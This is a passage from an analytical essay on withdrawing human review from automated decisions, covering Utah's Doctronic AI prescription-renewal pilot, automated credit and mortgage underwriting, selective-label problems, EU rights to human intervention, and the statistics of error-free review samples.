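Doctronic's system in Utah renews prescriptions, and it is rarely clear later whether a renewal was right. A patient who stays on the wrong dose of a blood pressure drug may have a stroke in five years or may be fine, and nobody can be sure how much the renewal contributed.

Patients confirm their identity, photograph their old prescription or pill bottle and pay $4. The system checks a national pharmacy database, asks about side effects and other medicines, and renews the prescription or passes the request to a doctor. It covers about 190 drugs and is not allowed to change a treatment or start a new one.

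When the company applied, its main evidence was a comparison with clinicians in 500 urgent care cases, which is a different task from renewing prescriptions. Its proposal to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy shows that the 99.2 percent figure, which measured agreement on treatment plans, was a lenient test. The system and the clinician gave the same leading diagnosis in only 81 percent of cases. They disagreed on the diagnosis in 95 cases but on treatment in only four, so the evaluators counted the plans as matching in at least 91 cases where the diagnoses differed. That can be reasonable, since two different viruses may call for the same rest and fluids. A prescription renewal leaves less room for such disagreement, because the drug and dose are fixed and the question is whether this patient should still take them.

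The plan for withdrawing doctors has three phases, but accounts of it differ. Healthesystems' *Utah Launches AI Prescription Renewal Pilot Program for Chronic Conditions* (2026) describes doctors reviewing the first 250 patients' renewals before they go to a pharmacy and the next 1,000 afterwards, then sampling 5 to 10 percent each month. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) and an earlier report by Salivio say the 250 applies to each group of medicines. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the company will check only 10 percent of cases in the second phase. That difference matters for safety because a review of all 1,000 would find ten times as many mistakes as a 10 percent sample. Even if doctors found no errors in 250 reviews, the AI could still be making a mistake in about one renewal out of 80.

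### The 91 percent and the other 9

In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* explains that in the other 9 percent, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results. Those renewals weren't necessarily wrong, but a careful doctor wasn't ready to sign them.

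A second physician then reviewed the cases the first had questioned and often sided with the machine. At least one of the two agreed with the machine in 97 percent of cases, which is the figure the company has used in public. This way of counting is generous because reviewing only the disputed cases a second time could only raise the agreement rate.

Of every 100 recommendations, the first physician questions 9, and the second approves 6 of those. If the two are equally strict, the second also questions 9 in total, including 6 that the first approved. Both physicians would then approve only 85. The same data would give an approval rate of 85, 91 or 97 percent, depending on whether a recommendation needs approval from both physicians, from a particular one, or from at least one.

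Utah has a fair answer to this in *Healthcare AI*, its slides for the medical board, which report that reviewers agree with the system about as often as they agree with each other. If doctors differ this much, no system could agree with all of them, and some of the 9 percent disagreement reflects differences among doctors rather than the system's mistakes.

A harder problem is that the physicians judged each renewal on information the system had gathered. If it failed to ask about dizziness, the doctor would not know about it and might well approve the renewal. Nonalgorithmic quotes researchers in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, who found no public evidence that the system can access laboratory results or doctors' notes: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." Some drugs on the list, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, require blood tests for safe use, and reviewing physicians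 sometimes wanted laboratory results that the system may be unable to get.

Physicians thought the system was overly cautious in 31 percent of the cases it passed to them. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. That would help patients with simple requests, but it would change the approval threshold after the company had collected its evidence. The state said it welcomed the caution and was not rushing to reduce it.

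Nonalgorithmic reports less favorable later data, obtained by Utah journalists. The service received 2,317 requests from January through September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. The other patients may have given up, asked for a drug that isn't on the list or gone to a doctor instead. The agreement rates therefore leave out most of the people who tried to use the service. If each group of medicines needs 250 completed renewals, no more than two groups could have reached that number in nine months.

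Reviewers also flagged 13 renewals for safety concerns on which both physicians disagreed with the AI. If all 13 were among the completed renewals, they made up more than 2 percent of that total. At that rate, a service that renewed a million prescriptions a year would produce over 20,000 such cases. It is unclear how serious the 13 were. In the first months, Doctronic's own analyses of its disagreements with physicians rated none worse than "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

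The same page also mentions a test in which outside experts tried to make the system misbehave and found potential vulnerabilities. The state replied that safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely and that the system cannot dispense controlled drugs. Both may be true, but an agreement rate among ordinary patients cannot show how the system responds to someone who lies to it.

The state also does not yet have good evidence that the service helps. The company's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, says that 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medicines, and attributes about 30 percent of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription. But that 30 percent includes people who cannot afford the drug, and a faster renewal will not help them. Utah has scheduled most measurements of benefit for the later phases, after doctors have reduced their oversight.

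### The medical board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board learned about the pilot after it had started. On 20 April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They argued that each refill requires a doctor to reassess the patient, adjust the dose and look for side effects, and that patients who refill without this review may stay on outdated treatment "for months or years".

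The state refused the next day. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce said the pilot was already operating safely because a licensed physician reviewed every renewal. It promised that the second phase would start only after the first had been consistently safe.

This was a good reason not to stop the pilot in April, but it doesn't answer the board's objection to the third phase, because the state defended the programme by pointing to the review that the programme is meant to remove. The state also invited the board to examine agreement rates, but these can't settle the board's main point. If many doctors already renew prescriptions without reassessing patients, a system that does the same will agree with them. Such renewals would be an argument either for automation, since patients would lose nothing, or for doctors doing the job better.

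There is less accountability for AI renewals than the physicians' names on the prescriptions suggest. The state agreed with Doctronic not to discipline a clinician simply for being the named prescriber on an AI renewal, provided the clinician has no direct contact with the patient. It also waived the system's usual duty to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient. Patients can still sue, but they might have less evidence to prove that a renewal harmed them.

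The critics won some changes. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) summarises a March commentary that criticised the lack of plans for an independent evaluation. The state has since arranged one, removed a drug from the list and formed a working group with the board.

### Expansion before the results

In July, Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first phase, in which doctors approved every renewal. Nonalgorithmic wrote in November that the state was only then reviewing the company's figures, with the help of ten volunteer clinicians.

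Utah expanded without waiting for that review. In October it approved three more pilots, which cover first prescriptions for acne, refills, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). All three could eventually run without human review, according to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026). The acne system, from Nolla Health, will also go through three stages of physician review (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). The state's slides for the board mention about 40 further proposals.

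A first prescription is a bigger step than a renewal because no doctor has already decided that the patient needs the drug. The system has to recognise when a patient who asks about one problem has a more serious one. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York tested a consumer chatbot on a related skill in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 60 cases and varied each in 16 ways, for instance by adding a relative who played down the symptoms.

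The chatbot recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes, but it rated 52 percent of the emergencies as less urgent than doctors had. It told some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, which can kill within a day or so, to see a doctor in the next 24 to 48 hours. It did best on moderately urgent cases, so an average over all the cases would have hidden its most dangerous mistakes.

OpenAI has replaced its models several times since then, and the chatbot was given written case summaries and could not ask questions. The result is therefore weak evidence about today's chatbots and no evidence about Doctronic or Nolla. But the method would suit Utah. The state could write renewal requests in which a patient mentions in passing a symptom that should stop the renewal, and count how often the system stops it. Unlike the agreement rate, this test would compare the system's decisions with a right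 answer that doesn't depend on which questions the system asked.

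## Credit decisions: what repayment records leave out

A lender eventually finds out whether each borrower repays or defaults, but nobody finds out whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid. The clear outcomes of past loans helped to make credit one of the first serious decisions that organisations handed over to formulas. The American company Fair Isaac, whose FICO score lenders still use, sold its first scoring system in 1958, four years after Paul Meehl's book on experts and formulas.

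### A formula with legal standing

Congress banned several kinds of discrimination in lending in the 1970s, and the regulators who wrote the detailed rules, known as Regulation B, had to decide how to treat credit scores. Lenders may not score applicants on race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. Age is an exception. As the Federal Reserve (2010) explained in testimony, a lender may use age as a predictive factor in a scoring system that is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound". The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) sets four conditions for that status:

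1. The data come from a comparison of creditworthy and non-creditworthy people who applied within a reasonable preceding period.
2. The system's purpose is to judge creditworthiness for the lender's legitimate business interests, such as reducing bad debts.
3. Its developers used accepted statistical methods to build and validate it.
4. The lender revalidates it periodically and adjusts it to keep it predictive.

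Regulation B calls any method of assessing credit applicants "judgmental" unless it is a properly tested formula. A loan officer may consider age only where it bears on another factor, such as how soon an applicant's income will fall at retirement. A properly tested formula may use age directly, as long as age doesn't count against anyone aged 62 or over.

This privilege is narrow. The trade site BankersOnline explains that the definition exists only to govern the use of age in credit scoring. It sets no minimum accuracy, and it removed no duty to have people review decisions, because Regulation B had never imposed one. It does require some oversight of the scoring system itself. A lender that buys a system from someone else must validate it on its own customers once it has enough of them, and if the system fails validation, it loses its status with that lender. A rule like this might have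 exposed the weakness of Epic's sepsis model sooner.

The first condition is hard to meet because it requires a comparison of applicants, and a lender's records show repayment only for those who received loans.

### Mortgages

Freddie Mac, which buys mortgages from American lenders, introduced software called Loan Prospector in 1995, and its competitor Fannie Mae soon followed. By 2002 about two thirds of home mortgages went through these or similar systems, according to Credit Slips' *Automated Underwriting* (2006).

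In *Automated Underwriting in Mortgage Lending* (2002), Susan Wharton Gates, Vanessa Perry and Peter Zorn compared the Loan Prospector software with human underwriters on nearly 1,000 loans that Freddie Mac had bought as part of an affordable housing programme. Underwriters had already rated each loan by hand. The researchers ran the software on the same files, then checked which borrowers fell at least 90 days behind. *Automated Underwriting* (Gates, Waldron and Zorn, 2003) reproduces the results for the 1995 version of the software.

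| Rating | Share of loans | Serious delinquency, where the average is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both accepted | 24.0% | 0.21 |
| Software accepted, underwriters flagged | 20.8% | 0.21 |
| Software flagged, underwriters accepted | 27.5% | 1.75 |
| Both flagged | 27.7% | 1.52 |

When the rows are combined, the loans the underwriters accepted went delinquent at 1.03 times the average rate and the loans they flagged at 0.96 times, so their ratings were no better than chance. The loans the software flagged went delinquent nearly eight times as often as those it accepted.

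The researchers worked for the company that owned the software, and about 1,000 loans from one programme is a small sample. The sample is also unusual because every borrower in the table had received a mortgage, including those the underwriters flagged, which is the only reason anyone could check the flags. The table leaves out people the original lender had refused outright.

Gates and colleagues also report that the 2000 version accepted 87 percent of the same loans, compared with 45 percent for the 1995 version. They attribute this to better prediction, which they say allowed Freddie Mac to accept more people on modest incomes. But the 2000 version also had a much looser threshold. It flagged fewer than 40 percent of the loans that later went delinquent, while the 1995 version flagged about 91 percent. That may have been a sensible trade, since most people the older version flagged were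 probably going to pay. Still, a looser threshold raises the acceptance rate even if prediction does not improve, so a higher acceptance rate is not evidence of greater accuracy.

### Two million car loan applications

The strongest evidence for automation in credit comes from a randomised experiment. One of the ten largest American car lenders introduced an automated system in 2013 and, for a time, assigned each application at random to the system or to human underwriters. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, report that the system's loans were 10.2 percent more profitable and defaulted 6.8 percent less often.

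These percentages are relative. In an earlier presentation by Jansen and colleagues, profit was 26.4 percent on the underwriters' loans and 29.1 percent on the machine's. The default rate was 1.6 percentage points lower on the machine's loans, which implies roughly 22 percent instead of 23.5. The loans went to risky customers, and both the underwriters and the machine misjudged many of them.

The experiment was a very fair test of what the lender wanted to know, because the lender ran it on its real applications and the researchers measured the results in money and defaults.

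The two methods did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the machine's lead grew as loans became riskier and more complex. This also contradicts the common advice to automate easy cases and leave hard ones to people. Part of the reason was that underwriters, unlike the machine, had an incentive to close deals because they were competing with other lenders. The lender required special approval and a higher interest rate when a risky borrower wanted more than 125 percent of the car's value, and the underwriters' loans just below that limit were unusually risky. Among loans there, the machine's were 8 percentage points less likely to default within three years. A lender might get some of the same benefit by changing how it rewards its staff.

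Borrowers might judge the experiment differently, because the machine charged 0.44 percentage points more interest on average, which accounts for some of the extra profit. Only 140,000 of about 2 million applications became loans. The other 93 percent, which include people who were approved but borrowed elsewhere, have no repayment record with this lender. The experiment therefore shows that the machine chose a more profitable set of borrowers, but not how many applicants who would have repaid were turned away by either method.

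### What a current lender reports

Upstart, an American company that uses AI to arrange loans for banks and investors, has gone much further. Upstart's *Form 10-Q/A* (2026), a filing with the financial regulator, reports that 91 percent of its loans in the first half of 2026 were fully automated, "with no human intervention by Upstart". The company arranged 983,370 loans in those six months.

The 91 percent is a share of loans made, so it doesn't show how many refusals a person looked at. For car loans and home equity credit, it covers the process only up to approval, because some later steps require a person.

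Upstart claims in its filing that its AI can "more accurately quantify the true risk of a loan", and that this has generally led to more approvals and lower interest rates than traditional lending. As its main evidence, the company compares investors' returns with the target it set when it made each loan. An investor who put equal sums into every quarter's personal loans from spring 2023 to early 2026 could expect about 10.8 percent a year, in line with the target. But Upstart expects five of those twelve quarterly groups to fall short.

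Returns are a better test than agreement with a loan officer, because investors lose money when the model is wrong. But returns are an average in which good quarters offset bad ones, and they include only people who got a loan. Upstart's conversion rate comes closest to describing everyone else. About 19 percent of requests for a rate led to a loan in the first half of 2026. The rest include people whom Upstart refused and people who didn't like the offer, and the conversion rate does not separate them. Upstart plans to stop publishing it in 2027, saying it no longer reflects how the business is doing.

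### 700 approved and 300 unknown

Suppose a lender approves 700 of 1,000 applicants, and 35 of them default. It can truthfully report that 95 percent of its approvals were sound, but it doesn't know how many of the 300 people it refused would have repaid. The lender learns whether applicants repay only if it approves them, which statisticians call the problem of selective labels.

The lender's accuracy over all 1,000 decisions depends almost entirely on the missing part.

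| Refused applicants who would have defaulted | Refused applicants who would have repaid | Correct decisions out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 270 | 695 |
| 150 | 150 | 815 |
| 270 | 30 | 935 |

The lender's records fit all three rows equally well, so its true accuracy could be 70 percent or 94 percent. A lender can also improve its published figure by refusing more people. If it approves only the 400 safest applicants and 8 default, 98 percent of its approvals are correct, regardless of how many of the other 600 would have repaid.

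Lenders can learn a great deal from years of repayment records about the loans they should have refused, but very little about the applicants they should have approved. When a borrower defaults, the lender loses money and has a record of its mistake. But if it refuses someone who would have repaid, the harm falls on the applicant, who loses a home or a car, and the lender records the refusal as a prudent decision.

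Selective labels can also mislead a lender that wants to replace its staff. Suppose loan officers interview 100 people with very low incomes and approve only the 20 who have a firm job offer. One of them defaults. The officers don't record the job offers, so a model trained on the lender's data will predict a 5 percent default rate for people with very low incomes. If 30 percent of the other 80 would have defaulted, the true rate for the whole group is 25 percent. The model looks accurate as long as the officers choose the borrowers, but it will underestimate defaults once they leave. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such unrecorded factors leads to inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations.

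Courts have the same problem as lenders, since they learn whether a defendant skips trial only if a judge has released the defendant. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the general problem that the data for judging a new system come from the decision system it is supposed to improve.

### Estimating what the refused would have done

Researchers have several ways to fill the gap, and each replaces the missing outcomes with an assumption.

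The simplest way to estimate how refused applicants would have repaid is to assume that they would have repaid as often as approved applicants with the same recorded details. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) requires two conditions for exact estimates of this kind: nothing outside the records influenced both the decision and the outcome, and every type of applicant had some chance of approval. The unrecorded job offers break the first condition. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that the second is rarely reasonable, because people whom every officer would refuse never appear in the outcome data. Without these conditions, a careful analyst can often give only a range.

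Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues found a way to use the differences between human decision-makers in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). They called it contraction, and tested it on decisions such as bail. In lending it would work as follows:

1. Two loan officers each receive 1,000 applicants at random. The strict one approves 700, of whom 35 default. The lenient one approves 850, of whom 68 default.
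2. An analyst has the model rank the lenient officer's 850 borrowers by risk and removes the 150 riskiest, which leaves 700.
3. Every one of the 850 has a known outcome, so the analyst can simply count. If 40 of the 68 defaulters are among the 150 removed, 28 remain.

At the same approval rate, the model would have had 28 defaults and the strict officer had 35. The analyst could make this comparison without guessing how anyone would have behaved.

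The method depends on the officers seeing similar applicants, which random assignment ensures. It also assumes that the model would have refused the 150 people whom even the lenient officer turned down, because their outcomes are missing. Finally, it needs officers who differ in leniency. A fully automated lender applies one threshold to everybody, so it has no lenient officer to learn from. Inconsistent human judgment is expensive, as Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein showed, but here it produces evidence that a consistent system does not.

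Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, used two other approaches to study American mortgages. Many people who are refused a mortgage have other debts, such as a car loan, so one approach was to check whether they kept up those payments. Among people who got mortgages, defaults on other loans closely tracked mortgage defaults. The approach works only if the same is true of people who were refused, and it excludes anyone with no other debt.

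The study also uses the government's periodic examinations of how well banks serve their local communities. Banks lend more freely just before an examination, so some applicants get mortgages that the bank would normally have narrowly refused. Their repayments show how likely borderline applicants are to repay, but reveal much less about people far from the cutoff.

A lender could avoid most of these assumptions by lending to a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse. If it refuses 30,000 people a year, lends to 300 of them anyway, and 60 default, it can estimate the default rate among the refused at 20 percent, give or take about 4.5 points. At $5,000 per default, it would lose $300,000, partly offset by interest from the 240 who repay, which is not much for a lender of this size. But a default also damages the borrower's credit record, so a responsible lender would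 leave the riskiest applicants out of the sample and still wouldn't learn how often they default.

Upstart holds loans on its own books to test its models on newer products. It loses money on those loans if the models are wrong. But it makes them only to people it has decided to lend to, so they don't show whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

### When lenders stopped asking

A model can also fail because the people who use it change their behaviour. Uday Rajan, Amit Seru and Vikrant Vig studied this in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (2015), using American subprime mortgages (loans to people with poor credit) from 1997 to 2006. Lenders increasingly sold these loans to investors, who saw a few reported facts about each borrower, such as the credit score and the size of the loan relative to the house's value. As a result, lenders had less and less reason to care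 about anything that wasn't reported to investors.

In a hypothetical example, 100 people with the same credit score and down payment apply for loans in 1998. The lender's staff call employers and turn away 20 applicants whose jobs look shaky. Of the 80 who get loans, 6 default, so a model trained on these loans predicts a 7.5 percent default rate for such borrowers. By 2006 the lender expects to sell each loan within weeks and has stopped calling employers. An identical group of 100 applicants all get loans, and 8 of the 20 with shaky jobs default in addition to 6 of the other 80. The default rate is now 14 percent, but the model still predicts 7.5 percent.

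The real data showed the same pattern. A model that Rajan, Seru and Vig fitted to the early loans predicted too few defaults among the later ones, and the errors were worst for borrowers for whom unreported information mattered most. The lenders, not the economy, caused this distribution shift by dropping checks that had helped to make the model look accurate.

A model's record is a weak justification for removing human review if people were screening the cases while the record was building up, because the record reflects the screeners' work as well as the model's. The periodic revalidation that Regulation B requires would eventually reveal any change in performance after the screening stopped, but borrowers can take years to default. Rising house prices also hid many problems until 2007 because borrowers in trouble could sell or refinance.

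The episode doesn't show that human underwriters are better, since people decided to stop telephoning and the lenders who employed them profited from it. A system with fixed rules about which checks to make might have kept making the calls for longer.

### The pandemic

*When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) examines how automated and human lending decisions performed before and after COVID-19 began. The lending arms of Nissan and Volkswagen automated more of their decisions above certain credit scores, so Khoei could compare similar borrowers just above and below those scores. Before the pandemic, automated and human-approved loans performed about equally. After it began, automated loans became 14.3 percentage points more likely to default within three years, relative to human-approved loans.

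That number is too large to take literally, since only 2.7 percent of all loans in the sample defaulted within three years. The share of automated loans rose by only about 8 percentage points at the cut-offs, so the method multiplies a difference in defaults of around one point, along with any error in it, by about twelve. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size, because Khoei also found that lenders who had automated everything did worse after the pandemic began than lenders who used both methods. The damage was concentrated among borrowers with low incomes and low scores.

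The underwriters responded, sensibly it seems, by making smaller and shorter loans, while the automated systems mostly carried on as before. Government relief kept credit scores high by letting many people pause their payments, and a person who read the news could discount those scores. Upstart now tries to allow for such changes with an index of economic conditions. In June 2026 the index was about 1.5, meaning that the economy was raising the risk of Upstart's unsecured personal loans to roughly 50 percent above the baseline.

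Lenders that used both automated and human underwriting moved some loans to human underwriters during the pandemic, but not many, because their staff were already busy and hiring took time. A lender that had dismissed its underwriters would have found it even harder. Organisations that remove human review can restore it only as fast as they can find and train people, although they often describe the removal as reversible if performance drops. Finding and training people is especially hard during a crisis.

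### Thin credit files

An average can also hide weaker predictions for people about whom the lender has little information. Blattner and Nelson matched the credit records of 50 million Americans with data on their mortgages and backgrounds. VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, predicted default 7 to 9 percent less well for minority or low-income mortgage applicants than for others, as measured by the area under the curve.

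Bias in the formula contributed little to the gap. The researchers fitted a separate model to each group and gave minority borrowers more weight, but neither change narrowed the gap much, even with modern machine learning. The main problem was the credit files. People with few past loans or a short credit history have files that give any model less information. Differences in what the files contained explained about half of the gap.

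A less precise score can lead a lender to refuse more applicants, rather than helping some and hurting others at random. Suppose half of all applicants have a 2 percent risk of default and half have a 14 percent risk, and the lender approves anyone whose estimated risk is below 5 percent. For people with thick files, the score puts 95 percent in the right half. Those with a good score have an average risk of 2.6 percent, so the lender approves them. For people with thin files, the score puts only 60 percent in the right half. Even those with a good score have an average risk of 6.8 percent, so the lender refuses all applicants with thin files, including those whose true risk is 2 percent.

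Each of these estimates is correct. People with thin files and good scores would default 6.8 percent of the time, so an audit of the model's calibration would find nothing wrong. People the lender refuses don't get the loan that would have added to their file, so they face the same problem the next time they apply. Blattner and Nelson estimate that making scores equally precise would cut the gap in approval rates by about half. Nearly half of the additional approvals for minority applicants would be loans that the lender had been wrong to refuse even on its own commercial terms.

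A human reviewer with the same thin file is unlikely to do better, and the car loan experiment suggests that people do worse than machines on these difficult cases. More information, such as two years of rent receipts, does help. Either a person or a well-designed system can ask for it, but the applicant needs a chance to provide it before the refusal becomes final.

### A right to a person in Europe

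Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects, however accurate the system is. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision, again regardless of the system's accuracy.

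For several years a lender could argue that Article 22 did not apply because an employee made the final decision. The EU's highest court greatly limited that argument in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have no remedy, since the bank could not explain the score and the agency would not count as having made a decision.

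The ruling addresses automation bias without using the term. Under it, an employee's approval doesn't make a decision human if the employee nearly always follows the score. The court did not specify how much reliance on a score is too much, and a bank may not know how much its staff rely on the score unless it records how often they depart from it.

In 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company 492,000 euros. The company's software had rejected credit card applications from several customers with good credit, and the company failed to explain the decisions properly when they asked. The fine was for the poor explanations, not for the use of software or its error rate. A company with a much more accurate system would have owed the same explanations to the customers it refused.

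The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which member states must apply from 20 November 2026, goes further than Article 22 in one respect. The right to human intervention arises whenever an assessment of creditworthiness *involves* automated processing of personal data, even if a person also took part. Consumers can demand a clear explanation, give their own view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. (The EU AI Act adds separate duties for credit scoring systems.)

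Review on request works for refused loans because applicants know they were refused, and it takes little staff time. If a lender refuses 300 of 1,000 applicants and 15 of them ask for a half-hour review, the reviews take seven and a half hours. Checking all 1,000 applications with the same care would take 500 hours. Successful appeals also provide a little of the missing evidence, since the lender learns whether people its model refused go on to repay, although these people are not a random sample of those refused.

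Governments have been making it easier to automate decisions. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR so that a company could rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. The proposal keeps the right to human intervention and needs approval from the European Parliament and the member states to become law. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations automate most significant decisions without fitting one of the old exceptions, with tighter limits where the decision uses sensitive data such as health records. People can still get an explanation, object to the decision and ask for a person to review it.

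The practical change for lenders is modest because they could often already rely on the contract exception. Both reforms leave it to applicants to request the review. Someone charged 22 percent interest because of a thin credit file may never learn that a fuller file would have earned them a 14 percent rate, and that they therefore had a reason to request a review.

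## How much checking would justify withdrawing review

NHS England lets a hospital end second reads once it has "local confidence", and Utah's plan starts with 250 reviewed renewals. An organisation has to choose an acceptable error rate on grounds other than statistics. It can then use statistics to estimate how many cases people must check to support the claim that the system meets that rate.

### The rule of three

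Suppose a system makes a serious error in a share *p* of cases, and an error in one case doesn't make an error in another more likely. The chance of finding no serious error in *n* cases is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the error rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance of occurring:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

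*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember it whenever a colleague reports a series of operations without complications.

If doctors review 250 renewals and find no serious error, the upper limit on the serious error rate is 3 ÷ 250, or 1.2 percent. The true rate may be far lower, but 250 reviews aren't enough to show that. To show that a system makes fewer than one serious error in 10,000 cases, reviewers would need to check about 30,000 cases and find none. Doctronic's system completed fewer than 600 renewals in nine months, and at that pace 30,000 would take more than 37 years.

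A single serious error raises the limit to about 4.7 ÷ *n*, so the reviewers would need about 47,000 cases. Even a system that makes one serious error per 100,000 cases, ten times better than the target, has a 26 percent chance of making at least one in the first 30,000. After an error, the organisation should extend the count rather than restart it, because even a poor system will eventually produce a clean run if the count restarts after every error.

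A clean safety record also means little unless someone looked properly for harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the search was, how many patients it covered and for how long. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Department of Commerce said that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. That is mildly reassuring, but a patient harmed by a renewal might not know it after three months.

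### Hundreds of millions of miles

Makers of driverless cars have the same problem on a much larger scale, because human drivers cause few deaths per mile. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need about 12.5 years.

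Showing that the cars are better than people takes much longer. If they were 20 percent safer, the same fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years, to have an 80 percent chance of showing it. If they were only 5 percent safer, it would have to drive 215 billion miles. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match the human injury rate, and the fleet could drive that in two months. Similarly, an organisation can often measure a system's ordinary errors before it withdraws review, but it will struggle to measure the rare disastrous ones.

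Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, pointed out that 10,000 cars could cover the 275 million miles in six weeks. But a company would have to put the cars on the road before it had evidence that they were safe enough to be there. Organisations that decide benefits or moderate posts have less of a problem, because a person can check each decision while the evidence accumulates. An organisation that handles a million cases a month gets about 30,000 a day, so it has little excuse for relying on a few hundred.

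### Why 30,000 cases may be too few

The rule of three holds only if errors are independent, but a system that mishandles one drug may do so for every patient who takes it. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the number of similar cases in each cluster and *ρ* measures how strongly errors within a cluster are correlated. With clusters of 20 and a *ρ* of 0.1, the divisor is 2.9. The 30,000 cases then count as about 10,300 independent ones, and the upper limit on the error rate after a clean record rises to about one in 3,400.

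A clean overall record can also hide a group for whom the system works badly. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) examined a language model that extracted facts such as housing problems and substance use from clinical notes. The model agreed with human annotators 88 percent of the time overall, but accuracy in the 28 categories ranged from 58 to 100 percent. There were only 81 notes, so even a category with no errors had an upper limit of nearly 4 percent on its error rate. If an organisation wants the limit of one in 10,000 to hold for each of ten patient groups, it needs 30,000 error-free cases from each, or 300,000 in total.

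Automation bias also makes a clean record less convincing. If reviewers who see the system's answer catch only half of the serious errors, a clean record of *n* cases counts as only *n* ÷ 2 cases, and Utah's 250 renewals would support a limit of 2.4 percent instead of 1.2. Inexperienced radiologists did much worse than that in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Reviewers should therefore record their own decision before they see the system's, at least for the cases that count as evidence.

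An update to the model invalidates some of the old evidence, because the new version may fail where the old one succeeded. The organisation can still reuse the 30,000 cases it has already checked by running both versions on them and having people examine only those where the answers differ. If the versions disagree on 1 percent, that is 300 cases. But if developers tuned the update on those same cases, it will do better on them than on new ones, so the test has to include some new cases.

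Evidence can also go out of date when the model stays the same. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammogram system on the records of 115,973 British women. The system recalled 6.3 percent of women scanned on an older machine and 10.9 percent of those scanned on a newer one from the same manufacturer.

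### Showing that a system is no worse than people

Organisations often want to show that a system is as good as its reviewers, but the rule of three is a poor tool for this. If a system has handled 250 cases without error and a doctor has handled 1,000, the upper limits on their error rates are 1.2 and 0.3 percent, but the gap reflects only the number of cases. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that comparing options by these limits can lead to incoherent assessments.

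No study can prove that two error rates are identical, so medical researchers testing a new method choose a *non-inferiority margin*, the largest loss of performance they would accept in return for other benefits such as lower cost. The new method passes if the whole confidence interval, the range of differences that fit the data, stays within the margin.

The choice of margin can decide the result. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Swedish MASAI trial could rule out an increase in interval cancers of more than 18 percent, just within its 20 percent margin. The same data would have failed a 15 percent margin. The 20 percent margin amounts to about 35 more interval cancers for every 100,000 women. AI support reduced readings by 44 percent, and patients and doctors should have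 as much say as statisticians in whether that is worth the risk.

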